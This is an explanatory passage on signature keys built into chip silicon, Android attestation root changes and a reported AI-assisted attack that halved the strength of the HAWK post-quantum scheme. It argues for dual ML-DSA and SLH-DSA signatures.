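The keys that a chip uses to check messages are harder to replace. If the permanent boot code accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, an owner who computed the manufacturer's private key could install firmware with no meter. If the license check also accepted only those signatures, the owner could forge licenses. An update can't fix either weakness because both checks are built into the silicon.

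Verifiers also need time to adopt a new root key. Google introduced a new root for Android attestation in February 2026, and phones that use remote provisioning were due to switch to it completely by April 10. Bayton's *Key attestation root certificate change* warns that verifiers that missed the deadline reject most modern Android devices. Verifiers also have to keep the old root for phones that can't switch. The new root is an elliptic-curve key, and its certificate runs until 2035. Android Developers lists an ML-DSA key as planned but gives no date.

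#### The failure of HAWK

A signature scheme labeled post-quantum can still be insecure. HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

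Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. A key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take only 2^64. A computer doing a trillion steps a second would finish in about seven months instead of 10^19 years.

Experts could quickly confirm the attack on HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. If a similar attack on a licensing authority's own signing method were published, the authority might have only days before the first forged reports.

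No production system used HAWK, so the attack caused no damage. But a manufacturer whose chips could check only HAWK signatures could not have repaired them. ML-DSA relies on a different problem, though both involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If a designer used only ML-DSA, every chip's security would depend on lattice problems staying hard to solve.

A signature method that depends only on hashes, such as SLH-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, is a safer backup for the few public keys wired into a chip. Its signatures take about 8 to 50 kilobytes. That would be a burden on thousands of separate security blocks, but not on a monthly certificate or a firmware update. If the boot code and the license check each required both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature, an attacker would have to break both methods to get a forged message accepted.
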